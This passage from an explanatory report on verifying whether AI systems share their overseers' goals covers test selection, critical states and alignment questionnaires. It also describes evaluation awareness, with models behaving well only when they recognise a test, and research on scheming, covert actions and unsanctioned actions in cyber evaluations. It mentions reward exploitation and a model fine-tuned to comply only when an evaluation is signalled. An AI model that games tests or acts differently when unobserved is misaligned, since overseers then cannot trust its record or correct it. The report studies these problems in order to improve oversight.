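| System assigns the underpass | 50 / 32 | 45 / 42 |
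| System assigns the ridge road | 40 / 37 | 45 / 42 |

The crew does best if it follows an assignment to the ridge road, while the four-minute system scores best if the crew follows an assignment to the underpass. The crew doesn't know the system's rate, but it can draw up a table for each rate that would worry it and look for nights on which the crew's best cell differs from the system's.

The table also shows how checking a system can make its record misleading. If the four-minute system predicts that the crew will check every underpass assignment on a wet night, it scores better by assigning the ridge road (37 instead of 42, where lower is better). The crew would then see a cautious system, but it would stay cautious only while the checks continued.

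*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) recommends testing systems that act in many more situations than a team can list by running them through varied scenarios, though not every possible combination, to see whether they keep to a set of governing principles. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how a computer could help choose the scenarios. Their algorithm favours mazes where the mouse has high *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret only when the cheese is somewhere else, so the search tends to pick out the distinguishing mazes.

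This search made training more robust in most cases, but it worked less well when the algorithm had to estimate the best possible result instead of calculating it. A similar search could look for storms in which the system's route has the highest regret, meaning it falls furthest short of the best route by the crew's own standard. The regret on the flooded night is ten minutes.

### Critical states

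Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked the system itself to supply the important situations. A passenger who hears that a self-driving car has covered a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which situations it cannot handle. In most of them, it hardly matters what the car does. The researchers therefore show people how it acts in its *critical states*, where the choice of action makes a large difference:

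C = { s : maxₐ Q(s, a) − averageₐ Q(s, a) > t }

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward that the system expects after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *t* is a threshold. A situation is critical if the best action is much better than an action picked at random. Huang and colleagues also give a version for systems that don't estimate rewards, in which a situation is critical if the system is almost certain to choose one particular action.

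In the main study, 60 people judged two simulated drivers, one trained for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, at one per 700 and one per 640 time steps, but the second driver failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. People who saw each driver's ten critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the second driver than from the first (*p* = 0.001). People who watched a minute of driving, or saw randomly chosen situations, did not make this distinction. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant.

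Both drivers had learned from the same reward function, so the study shows that critical states can help people recognise an undertrained driver. It didn't test whether critical states help people recognise a driver with different priorities. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because the formula uses the system's own estimates of what matters.

On a dry day, the four-minute system expects a total of −22 from the underpass and −37 from the ridge road, so the best choice beats the average of −29.5 by 7.5. On the flooded night, the totals are −32 and −37, and the best choice beats the average by only 2.5. At the crew's rate, that difference would be 5. With a threshold of 4, the system would therefore show the crew only the dry day, where they agree, and leave out their disagreement on the flooded night.

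People are poor at noticing such omissions. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 72 people judged a system that played the video game Pong. Their opinion of it fell sharply when they saw it choose a wrong action in a critical state. When a critical state was left out, their trust ratings did not fall, although they were slightly more inclined to take control. A crew would do better to make its own list of critical situations first, then ask what the system would do in each.

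### Can a machine make a sacrifice?

Strain tests, in which one partner can help another only by sacrificing some of its own interests, are also informative, but whether a machine sacrifices anything by helping depends on its objective. A drone that breaks off its own search to light the road for an ambulance uses battery charge, which matters to its owner but may not count in the drone's objective.

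Such a sacrifice could be defined as choosing an action when another available action would have scored higher on the system's own objective. But a system that maximises its objective would do this only by mistake. The four-minute system chooses the underpass on the flooded night because it would lose five points by choosing the ridge road. If a system chose the ridge road that night without expecting a check or making a planning error, the crew should conclude that its rate is above six minutes per point of risk. The choice would show that the system values the crew's safety more than they had feared, but the system would not have given up anything it valued more.

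It is more useful to compare the system's behaviour with what it does when no teammate needs help. If the drone always conserves its battery when it works alone, but uses charge to light the crew's road, then the crew's need outweighs something the drone otherwise pursues. A strain test can measure a trade-off this way.

It is less clear that a record of good behaviour can show commitment. When a colleague makes a sacrifice to help, people expect her to help in other ways too, because they have long experience of which dispositions occur together in people. They have no comparable experience of machines. Brown and Young's agents had consistent preferences, but these depended on details of training that an observer could not have guessed from one choice. The drone that lights the road might still continue its search instead of carrying a message. A team would need to test each important trade-off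 separately, and should be careful about the feelings that one apparently generous act produces.

### Systems that recognise a test

Even a well-chosen test is useful only if the model behaves similarly outside it. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can lead it to behave differently during the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. The researchers asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of "evaluation" answers. A model's result was the chance that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest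 model did best in each of the three commercial families.

These scores come from models that were asked directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. The scores also depend on the materials. About 11% of the variation in how test-like the real-use transcripts seemed came from which model wrote them, and the real conversations came from public sources that may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

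Studies using other methods also found that models can distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' ability to detect tests increased with their size, following a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that signals in the internal activity of all six models it studied separated test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale.

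Models sometimes suggest, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so silence is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

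A model can recognise a test without acting differently in it, but according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), such recognition has already influenced the results of behavioural tests of alignment. OpenAI faced this problem when it trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to follow a written policy against scheming. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, but OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might have contributed to the improvement.

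Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system is aligned if a misaligned system might recognise the test and behave well because of it. Suppose a crew is 80% confident that its system is aligned, and an aligned system would always pass the test. If a misaligned system never recognises the test and passes it 10% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a pass should raise the crew's confidence to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.02), or 98%. But if a misaligned system recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 82% of the time, and a pass should raise the crew's confidence only to 83%. Repeating the test may add little, because a system that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

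Bad conduct in a test is harder to dismiss. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed unsanctioned actions by models during the institute's own cyber evaluations, recommends treating misconduct as important evidence of failed alignment even if the model believed that the situation was simulated and nobody would be harmed. Such a belief makes it less certain that the model would do the same in real use. But one of the paper's reasons is that some models state that they are in a simulation even when they are in real use, and a model with that mistaken belief could do real damage.

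### Realistic tests and real records

Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, or by starting from records of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took the second approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the new model saw real requests, it showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

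The researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after release. Where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts got 7 right. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. The researchers also predicted that one form of cheating, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model, and think engineers could correct many of them.

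A representative sample of real use has the same problem as the 300 tasks, because it contains divergent situations only as often as they occur. OpenAI can partly overcome this with volume, since the study drew on about 1.3 million conversations, but a rescue team with 300 assignments cannot. The team could combine the two approaches by searching its records for the few nights when roads flooded and replaying those forecasts to the system alongside live ones. The replay would have to look like a live emergency in every detail the system can detect. It would also test only the first assignment, because the records cannot show how the water, the crew and the people waiting would have responded to a different choice.

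## Can a short test verify that objectives match?

A crew can choose questions that a teammate with different goals would answer differently, so a few questions might reveal more than years of ordinary assignments. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out how few questions would be enough. They compare their test to a driving test, in which the examiner sets a few tasks that a bad driver would get wrong.

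They begin by defining what the test should establish. Let R be the person's reward function. Write V(s) for the total reward, by the person's standard, that the agent will collect from situation *s* onwards, and V\*(s) for the most that any agent could collect from there. The agent is approximately aligned, with tolerance ε, if

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation *s*

When ε is zero, alignment is exact. The definition depends on the worst situation, however rare. A rescue system that chooses perfectly on 999 nights but loses 41 points on one flooded night is not aligned with a tolerance of 5. The definition does not include the agent's own reward function.

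The aim is then to find the smallest set of questions for which any agent outside the tolerance has at most a small probability of passing, and any agent within it has at most another small probability of failing. Both limits are needed because an examiner could meet either one alone without asking any questions, by failing everyone or by passing everyone.

### The flooded road

Suppose an agent can drive to a street by a dry route with four road cells, or by a short route with one road cell and one flooded cell. The team's weights are −1 for a road cell and −50 for a flooded cell, so the dry route scores −4 and the short one −51. For an agent with weights *r* and *f*, the routes score 4*r* and *r* + *f*. It prefers the dry route if

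3*r* − *f* > 0

An agent with weights of −1 and −5 passes this test, since −3 + 5 is 2. An agent with weights of −1 and −2 fails, since −3 + 2 is −1.

Now suppose the dry route on another map has ten cells. The condition there is 9*r* − *f* > 0, and the agent that passed the first test fails this one:

| Weights (road, flooded) | 3*r* − *f* | Choice if the dry route has 4 cells | 9*r* − *f* | Choice if the dry route has 10 cells |
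|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −50 (the team) | 47 | Dry | 41 | Dry |
| −1, −5 | 2 | Dry | −4 | Flooded |
| −1, −2 | −1 | Flooded | −7 | Flooded |

On the longer map, the second agent drives through the water and loses 41 points by the team's standard. Its pass on the first map was correct but applied only to that map.

Each condition is a *half-space constraint*, because it divides all possible weights into an acceptable half and an unacceptable half. In general, for every situation *s*, every best action *a* and every worse action *b*, the agent's weights *w* must satisfy

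*w* · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

Φ(s, a) counts how much of each feature the agent would meet if it took action *a* and then acted as well as possible by the person's standard. The counts are (4, 0) for the dry route and (1, 1) for the short one, and their difference, (3, −1), gives the condition above. The set of rewards that satisfy all the constraints is the aligned reward polytope. An agent that scores everything as zero is outside it, because each constraint requires a value greater than zero.

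The test can be short because many constraints are redundant. Any agent that treats road cells as a cost and satisfies 9*r* − *f* > 0 also satisfies 3*r* − *f* > 0, so an examiner who cares about both maps needs to ask only about the longer map. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find and remove such redundant questions on larger maps.

### Which questions give certainty?

Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is possible if the agent is rational and its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. In their proof, a rational agent takes only actions that are best under its own reward function. The examiner can ask about any of four things:

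- **The weights.** The examiner puts them straight into the constraints.
- **The reward for particular situations.** The scores for one road cell and one flooded cell reveal both weights. With more features, the examiner needs more situations.
- **The values of situations and actions,** meaning the total reward the agent expects from them. Subtracting the value of where an action leads, discounted if the agent discounts the future, leaves the reward for that step.
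- **Preferences between trajectories.** If the agent would rather cross four road cells than one road cell and one flooded cell, 3*r* − *f* must be positive. One such question can check one constraint.

Questions about single actions give less certainty. An agent with weights of −1 and −3 scores both routes on the first map at −4. It might take the dry route during the test and the flooded one the next day, and both choices would be rational. A preference question can reveal the tie if the agent can answer that it has no preference.

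An action also shows only the first step of a plan. If a left turn leads to both the dry route and another flooded shortcut, an agent that turns left might be heading for either. The examiner would have to ask about the next junction too, and in the worst case about every situation. Tests made of single actions, including those that use critical states, are therefore heuristics. A perfectly aligned agent will pass if the examiner accepts any best action, but some misaligned agents will pass too.

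An AI system's weights, values and preferences allow exact verification, but a team that cannot look inside the system has to infer them from what it says and does. Its statements may be cheap talk. Actions with real consequences are harder to fake, but a single action does not allow exact verification.

### The two-environment theorem

A rescue team works on far more maps than it could test. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many others. Their proof builds on *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), in which an experimenter chooses the environments where an agent acts.

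The flooded road example shows why two environments might be enough. The team prefers the dry route on a map where it has 50 cells (−50 to −51) and the short route on a map where the dry one has 52 (−51 to −52). An agent that agrees both times must count a flooded cell as worse than 49 road cells but not as bad as 51. It will then agree with the team on every map that offers a dry route and the same short one, unless the dry route has 51 cells, when the team has no preference.

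The general argument is similar. The examiner already knows the person's score for each state, so the test only has to confirm that the agent's score is neither much higher nor much lower. Someone who didn't know the right score would have to search for it, which takes more environments.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. All the environments must have the same states and rewards, although their actions and the results of those actions can differ. The examiner has to know the person's reward for every state and be able to build whatever environment the test requires. The agent has to plan perfectly in every environment, using the same reward function.

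The examiner also sees the agent's whole policy, meaning its choice in every state. Each of the two "questions" is therefore a complete policy, and with 10,000 states the two would contain 20,000 choices. A simulator could collect these quickly, but a crew with a real ambulance could not.

### Results in simulation and with people

Brown and colleagues tested their methods in a wide range of *gridworlds* (simple maps made of square cells) and in a driving simulation. In one gridworld, where an agent has to cross an island without entering the water, two preference questions were enough to verify exact alignment.

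They also studied people with implicit values, who can say which of two trajectories they prefer but cannot write down a reward function. The examiner has to build the test from those preferences. With simulated human preferences, a six-question test identified aligned and misaligned agents with perfect accuracy. In a pilot with labels from real people, accuracy fell to 72%.

Suppose the 28% error rate applied equally to aligned and misaligned agents. A crew that was 80% confident in its system should then become 91% confident after a pass and 61% confident after a failure. Either result would be useful, but neither would justify handing over control or scrapping the system. The error rates for aligned and misaligned agents may also have differed, and a false pass could harm a rescue crew much more than a false failure. Either way, the gap between simulated and real preferences is a reason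 to examine the theorems' assumptions.

### Agents that plan badly

An agent that underestimates risk can pass a test of its weights and still drive into the water. For example, it might have exactly the team's weights of −1 and −50, but a flood map that gives the flooded cell only a 4% chance of being under water. It would then expect the short route to score −3.96 and prefer it to the dry route, which scores −4. The theorem excludes this agent by assuming that the agent plans correctly in the actual environment.

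Real agents also make some choices at random, which helps the examiner in one respect. Suppose an agent chooses once between the two complete routes by the rule that the Michigan robot used to model people deciding for themselves, which makes better options more likely but allows mistakes. With weights of −1 and −5, the agent would take the dry route about 88% of the time. With the team's weights, it would take that route almost always. A perfectly rational agent would take the dry route every time in both cases, so its choices would reveal less about its weights. But the examiner has to know how random the agent's choices are and repeat the question often enough to estimate the percentages. No practical number of repetitions would show whether the routes differ by 47 points or by 30.

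The result by Cao and colleagues about sufficiently different environments applies to agents of this kind. They also showed that a single environment is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant if the agent acts in it with two different *discount factors*, which set how much less it values later rewards than earlier ones. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a condition for checking whether the available environments are different enough. The condition is necessary and sufficient, so if the environments fail it, more data from them will not help. The paper extends the analysis to rewards that combine known features, and to cases where the examiner knows only roughly how actions lead from one state to another. The condition suits a rescue team better than the two-environment theorem because the team could check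 its existing maps instead of building arbitrary ones.

### Features that nobody asked about

The flooded-road test works only if road cells and flooded cells are all that matter to the agent. Suppose the agent also gives itself 60 points for every bridge it crosses, because its training data rewarded routes that happened to include bridges. If neither test map has a bridge, the agent passes with the team's weights of −1 and −50. On the first map with a bridge over deep water, it drives across, and its test answers would have given the crew no warning.

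Extra questions about roads and floods would not reveal the bonus. The examiner could change other features one at a time, as planners might when checking an explanation, but would find the bonus only if they thought to vary bridges or did so by accident. The proof depends on a fixed list of features, but the number of possible features has no obvious limit.

Approximate alignment makes this problem somewhat smaller. A hidden feature worth half a point per journey might never cause a loss larger than the team tolerates. But the team could be sure of that only if it knew the feature's weight and how often the feature could occur.

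### Answers that change when the test ends

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what a test can establish about an agent whose behaviour may depend on cues that it is being tested. The main theorem states that if two hypotheses about an agent predict identical behaviour throughout a finite test, no analysis of the test results can distinguish between them, even if they predict different behaviour elsewhere.

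In one example, an agent is tested on 1,000 layouts with a bridge across lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout, but in only half of the layouts in real use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. A third wants to take as few steps as possible, so it follows the safe path when there are many guardrails and takes a shortcut through the lava when there are few. All three cross safely in the test, so the results cannot show which agent the examiner has.

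Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the wording made the same intention less obvious. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often that happens when nobody intends it.

The theorem assumes two hypotheses that agree on the whole test and differ outside it, so it proves less than it may seem to. It would hold even for agents that could not recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and notes that constraints on an agent's behaviour outside the test could remove the ambiguity. Value alignment verification assumes constraints of this kind. If an agent always maximises one fixed set of weights, anyone who learns those weights from its answers can also predict what it will do elsewhere. Once those assumptions are in doubt,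 so is the inference from a passed test to other situations.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much an agent can change its behaviour between tests and real use. If the two are equally common, the probability of any kind of action can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in, measured with natural logarithms.

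If a cue distinguished the test from real use correctly 57% of the time, it would carry about 0.01 units of information, and the probability of driving through the water could differ between the two by at most about 14 percentage points. If the cue were right 90% of the time, the limit would be about 86 points. More realistic tests therefore provide stronger evidence, even if they are imperfect. But language models can already distinguish many tests from real use, so the limit may not reassure a crew much.

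The problem does not arise if engineers can read the weights directly from the program that makes the decisions.

### People who give different answers

The person's side of the comparison can also be wrong. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks changed their answers to the same pair about 6–20% of the time on average. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had earlier asked a smaller group the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks, also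 to find out whether asking people once is enough.

If the same rates applied to a six-question alignment test, and errors were independent, the chance that all six answers matched the person's usual view would be between 26% and 69%. When some answers didn't match, an examiner who required agreement on every question could fail an aligned agent or pass a misaligned one. Kidney allocation is probably harder than most questions about driving, so these figures are only an illustration.

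Keswani and colleagues also found that people were less consistent on difficult questions, where a model of their choices scored the two patients nearly the same. This is a particular problem for short tests, because the questions that constrain an agent's weights most are often those where the person's preference is weakest. On the flooded road, the best questions compared 50 road cells with 51 points of cost, and 52 with 51, which few people could answer reliably. This may help explain why accuracy fell with real people in the pilot, although the kidney study cannot confirm it.

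A tolerance above zero helps here. If ε is 5, an agent that takes the short route when the dry route has 50 cells loses only one point, so it is still acceptable. The examiner can instead ask about a 45-cell dry route, where the wrong choice loses six points and the team's preference should be a little clearer. A larger tolerance would allow easier questions but would also let worse agents pass.

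*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a test that works even if no one can state the person's reward function. A robot watches a person demonstrate a task and estimates how probable each possible reward function is. It then calculates how much its own policy would lose under each one and finds a limit that the loss is unlikely to exceed. For example, if the loss is below five points under 95 of 100 equally probable reward functions, the robot can be 95% confident that it will lose less than five points. If the limit is higher than the loss it is allowed, the robot asks for more demonstrations. In a user study, robots using this method performed as well as users wanted without needing too many demonstrations or perfect ones.

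This approach handles uncertainty about the person well, but the robot is running the check on itself. The calculation is useful only if the robot reports it honestly and the person's true reward function is among those it considers. The approach also assumes that inconsistent demonstrations are noise around one stable set of values, and that assumption may be wrong.

Some participants in the kidney study seemed to change how they decided, for example by considering fewer features in later sessions, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore the effects of tiredness, and that observers cannot tell which has occurred from people's choices alone. So in an alignment test, an agent that disagrees with the person's latest answer may not be mistaken. The examiner could repeat the question on another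 day and ask the person to explain any change.

### Tests for language models

There does not yet seem to be a short set of questions for language models that comes with a guarantee about the model's objective. The closest work infers objectives from a model's output or makes behavioural tests more efficient.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a reward function from pairs of short texts. One text in each pair comes from a model trained to be less toxic, and the other from the model before that training. The method assumes that the trained model's text usually scores higher on a weighted sum of features, and it estimates how probable different weights are. The features come from the model's internal representation of the text. The estimation runs in five rounds, each starting from the result of the one before.

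The estimates narrowed with each round, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the objective was becoming less ambiguous. This is only partly convincing because such estimates usually narrow as data accumulate, even if the true objective is not among the candidates. They also ran a stronger check, retraining the original model with the inferred reward. Toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward, except after the first round, when the model learned to exploit the poorly estimated reward with repetitive and broken text.

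The method worked less well for helpfulness, where the inferred reward picked the better text in about 73% of pairs. Bou and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is restrictive for complex behaviour. They could also check their answer because they knew the reward used to train the model. A team that wants to know whether a finished product shares its goals usually doesn't have that information.

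Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the Bar*, address the length of the test instead. They adapt a method from educational testing that chooses each question according to the answers so far. The method models the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−c(a − b)))

where *a* is how well the model conforms to the values being tested, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *c* is how sharply the question separates better models from worse ones. A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. For questions with the same *c*, one that the model has a 95% chance of passing provides only about a fifth as much information. Jiang and colleagues also train a second language model to write new questions at the right difficulty, so that the model under test cannot have seen them in training.

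Like the 50-cell and 52-cell maps, these questions are close to the point where the model's answer would change. But the test scores how well a model conforms and does not identify a set of possible objectives. Two models with the same score might fail different questions for different reasons, and the score puts no upper bound on how much either could lose in a situation outside the test.

Verification in Brown and colleagues' sense also requires a language model to have stable preferences that some reward function could represent. *VAL-Bench* (2025) proposes the consistency of a model's beliefs as a measure of value alignment. This is a useful preliminary check, because if a model's preferences change when someone rewords a question, its answers may not correspond to any single set of reward weights. But a model could also be consistent about values that the team rejects.

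Common benchmarks also don't measure how well people can check a model for themselves. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) audited 11 benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model's output helps users verify it. Several had detailed checklists or explanations, but these were for the people or models doing the scoring.

A team can still use a short test on a component that has an explicit reward function. The planners' system in the storm rescue weighs only minutes and risk, and the crew's rate is ten minutes per point. The crew could ask its route planner whether it would accept a nine-minute detour to remove one point of risk, and then an eleven-minute detour. A planner that accepts the first and refuses the second has a rate between nine and eleven minutes per point. The four-minute system would refuse both. If a language model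 writes the planner's messages, the crew should query the planner directly, because passing the test would not reveal the language model's objective.

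## How have researchers tried to measure shared goals?

To compare many systems, or one system before and after a change, researchers need a measure they can apply each time. Some have written questionnaires about what people believe a system is pursuing. Others test how well people understand the system's objective, or compare the objective itself with a person's preferences. A high score on one measure does not imply a high score on another, because a crew can understand a route planner's objective perfectly and still reject its priorities.

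### Asking people whether a system shares their values

Until recently, researchers studying whether people felt aligned with a system usually wrote their own untested questions. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) set out to replace these with a common questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. It measures how closely people think their own values, goals and preferences match those of a system they have watched at work.

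Researchers collected 1,429 statements from 79 existing questionnaires and removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. Seven experts then rated the remaining 274 for relevance, which left 106. Several hundred people each used these to rate one of six scenarios, including one in which a care robot enforces its buyer's health goals against the will of the person it looks after. The researchers then cut the list to 15 using *factor analysis*, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They dropped two more after testing a new sample of 259 people.

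The 13 statements fall into two groups. Eight concern "value understanding", or whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the person and why. Five concern "value manifestation", or whether its actions and their results reflect what the person wanted. There is also a six-item version. Suppose the ambulance driver completes it after a dry month with the four-minute system, and again after the flooded night, marking each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

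| Statement about the system | After the dry month | After the flooded night |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a different outcome than I do in this context | 1 | 5 |
| I reject its preferred action | 1 | 5 |
| Led me away from what I wanted | 1 | 4 |
| Understands how its actions affect me | 4 | 2 |
| Understands the world around us | 4 | 4 |
| Knows why I prefer a certain action | 3 | 2 |
| **Value manifestation** | 5.0 | 1.3 |
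| **Value understanding** | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| **Overall** | 4.3 | 2.0 |

The first three statements are complaints, so the researcher subtracts each answer from 6 before averaging. The overall score, which is the average of the two group scores, fell by more than half, although the system counted each point of risk as four minutes throughout. The scale worked as intended, since it is meant to measure what the driver believes.

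People answered the statements within each group consistently, with a *Cronbach's alpha* (a measure of such consistency that is at most 1) of about 0.9 for both groups. This shows that the statements in each group belong together, but not that they measure beliefs about goals.

As their main check, the researchers compared two pairs of systems that should differ in alignment. One self-driving car waited for oncoming traffic before turning left, while the other made a risky turn. One chatbot planned a budget trip to London, while the other planned it for London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Among 658 people, value manifestation was lower for the worse system in both pairs, by 0.81 standard deviations for the cars and 0.96 for the chatbots.

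The cars are a fair test because the risky one may have given up safety to save time. But a chatbot that sends someone to the wrong London has mainly made a mistake, and the chatbot pair produced the larger difference. Of the trust measures the researchers compared with value manifestation, the one for reliability and competence correlated with it most strongly (*r* = 0.67). They had predicted this because both concern whether a system produces the outcomes people want. For the same reason, a low value manifestation score may not show whether a system has different priorities or is bad at its job.

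The division into two groups may also partly reflect the wording of the statements. All five statements about manifestation are complaints and all eight about understanding are favourable, and people can respond differently to negative and positive statements whatever the subject. Some evidence against this explanation is that the two cars differed by 0.81 standard deviations on manifestation but only 0.24 on understanding, as one would expect if the statements measured different things and the cars differed mostly in what they did. Mixing complaints and praise within each group would be a better test.

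Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting the two group scores as well as the overall one. This seems important here because a system that understood the crew's priorities perfectly but acted on different ones could still score high on understanding, which is half of the total. Most of the evidence also comes from people who watched videos or read transcripts of systems they never used.

### Cooperation without a difference in goals

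In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires that cover teamwork more broadly. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about how a partner behaved during a task, for example whether it made clear what it wanted to achieve. The statements are based on eight qualities of a good partner in joint work, such as being predictable, accepting direction and knowing its own limits. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the respondent's own contribution and the partner's contribution. People answer both on a scale from 1 to 6.

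The researchers tried the scales on 409 people in three studies. One used the chatbots that corrected encyclopedia articles, and another asked electric car drivers about Tesla's trip planner. In the third, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and have to rely on limited hints from a partner. Each student played with a person, with a program whose rules came from human play, and with a program that had taught itself by playing with the rule-based one. The average ratings were:

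| Partner | Cooperativity (1–6) | Partner's contribution (1–6) | Own contribution (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based program | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Self-taught program | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

In Hanabi the players win or lose together, so all three partners were playing for the same score. The students still rated the self-taught program far lower. Attig and colleagues had expected this because people find its style of play hard to read. The ratings are therefore useful for learning what a partner is like to play with, but they would be misleading as evidence about its goals. Cooperativity also correlated most closely with perceived competence, with an average correlation of 0.74 across the samples.

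The last column suggests that people rate their own teamwork highly whoever their partner is. Attig and colleagues advise caution with these ratings, partly because people's answers to the three statements used to measure teamwork were not very consistent with each other in the Hanabi study (alpha was between 0.37 and 0.50).

Two statements in the Teaming Perception Scale deal directly with shared goals. One is about whether the respondent put the common goal ahead of individual ones, and the other is about whether the partner did. Both were among the worst-performing statements in the Hanabi study. Answers to the first had almost no relation to the rest of the scale, and people were unusually unsure how to answer the second. Attig and colleagues point out that Hanabi players have no individual goals that could compete with the shared one. A questionnaire therefore has the same limitation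 as a record of good behaviour, because people can say whether a partner puts the team first only if they have seen a situation where it might not have.

Attig and colleagues tested the statement that a partner realised the two had different approaches to achieving the goal. They dropped it because it fitted the rest of the cooperativity scale poorly and people were not confident in their answers. Hegemann and colleagues included it in their scale of value alignment, where it again had the weakest link to the other statements in its group. People may find it hard to judge whether a machine has noticed a disagreement, which is unfortunate for measurement because a teammate that notices a disagreement can raise it.

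### Common understanding, cohesion and good intentions

Hegemann and colleagues took three of their statements about understanding from Qingyu Liang and Jaime Banks's scale of perceived shared understanding. *On the Same Page* (Liang and Banks, 2025) describes the survey of 162 people that laid the groundwork for that scale. Participants copied in up to three exchanges from a successful or unsuccessful conversation with ChatGPT, then wrote about how they and the system had understood the situation similarly and differently.

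The researchers sorted the answers into eight themes. Goals were only part of one theme, "aligned operation", which also covered perspectives and methods. Other themes included whether the system understood the words, followed the conversation and gave satisfactory answers. For these users, shared understanding with a machine mostly meant being understood and getting a good result, so a high score for shared understanding could be weak evidence of shared goals.

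The US Army's research laboratory started from *cohesion*, the bond that makes team members want to stay and work together. In *Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023) drew 134 statements from scales for human teams and grouped them under five headings. Task cohesion is the closest to shared goals, since it includes a common understanding of the team's goals and commitment to them. The other headings cover the team's structure, relations between its members, how well they complement each other and how the team copes with difficulty.

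In an online study, the statements that worked best were mainly about complementarity, morale, leaders' direction and confidence in the team's ability to act. Neubauer and colleagues did not single out the statements about commitment to the task. Even a perfect measure of cohesion would not establish whether teammates share goals, because the ambulance crew could be proud of their team and want to keep working with the four-minute system without knowing its rate.

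Research on "autonomous agent teammate-likeness" comes closer to measuring shared goals because it separates people's beliefs about a machine's intentions from their beliefs about its capability. One of its six dimensions is perceived benevolent or altruistic intent. But a machine can have good intentions towards people in general without sharing its team's objective. The four-minute system might seem very benevolent because it puts so much weight on reaching trapped people quickly, but the crew would still object to the risk.

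Some researchers instead use general trust questionnaires. Existing ones were designed for relations between people or for automation, and may not capture what is particular to teams that include autonomous agents (*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, 2025).

### Testing what people know about an objective

People can feel that they share a system's goals while being wrong about what those goals are. Sanneman and Shah proposed four ways to test how well people understand a system's reward function:

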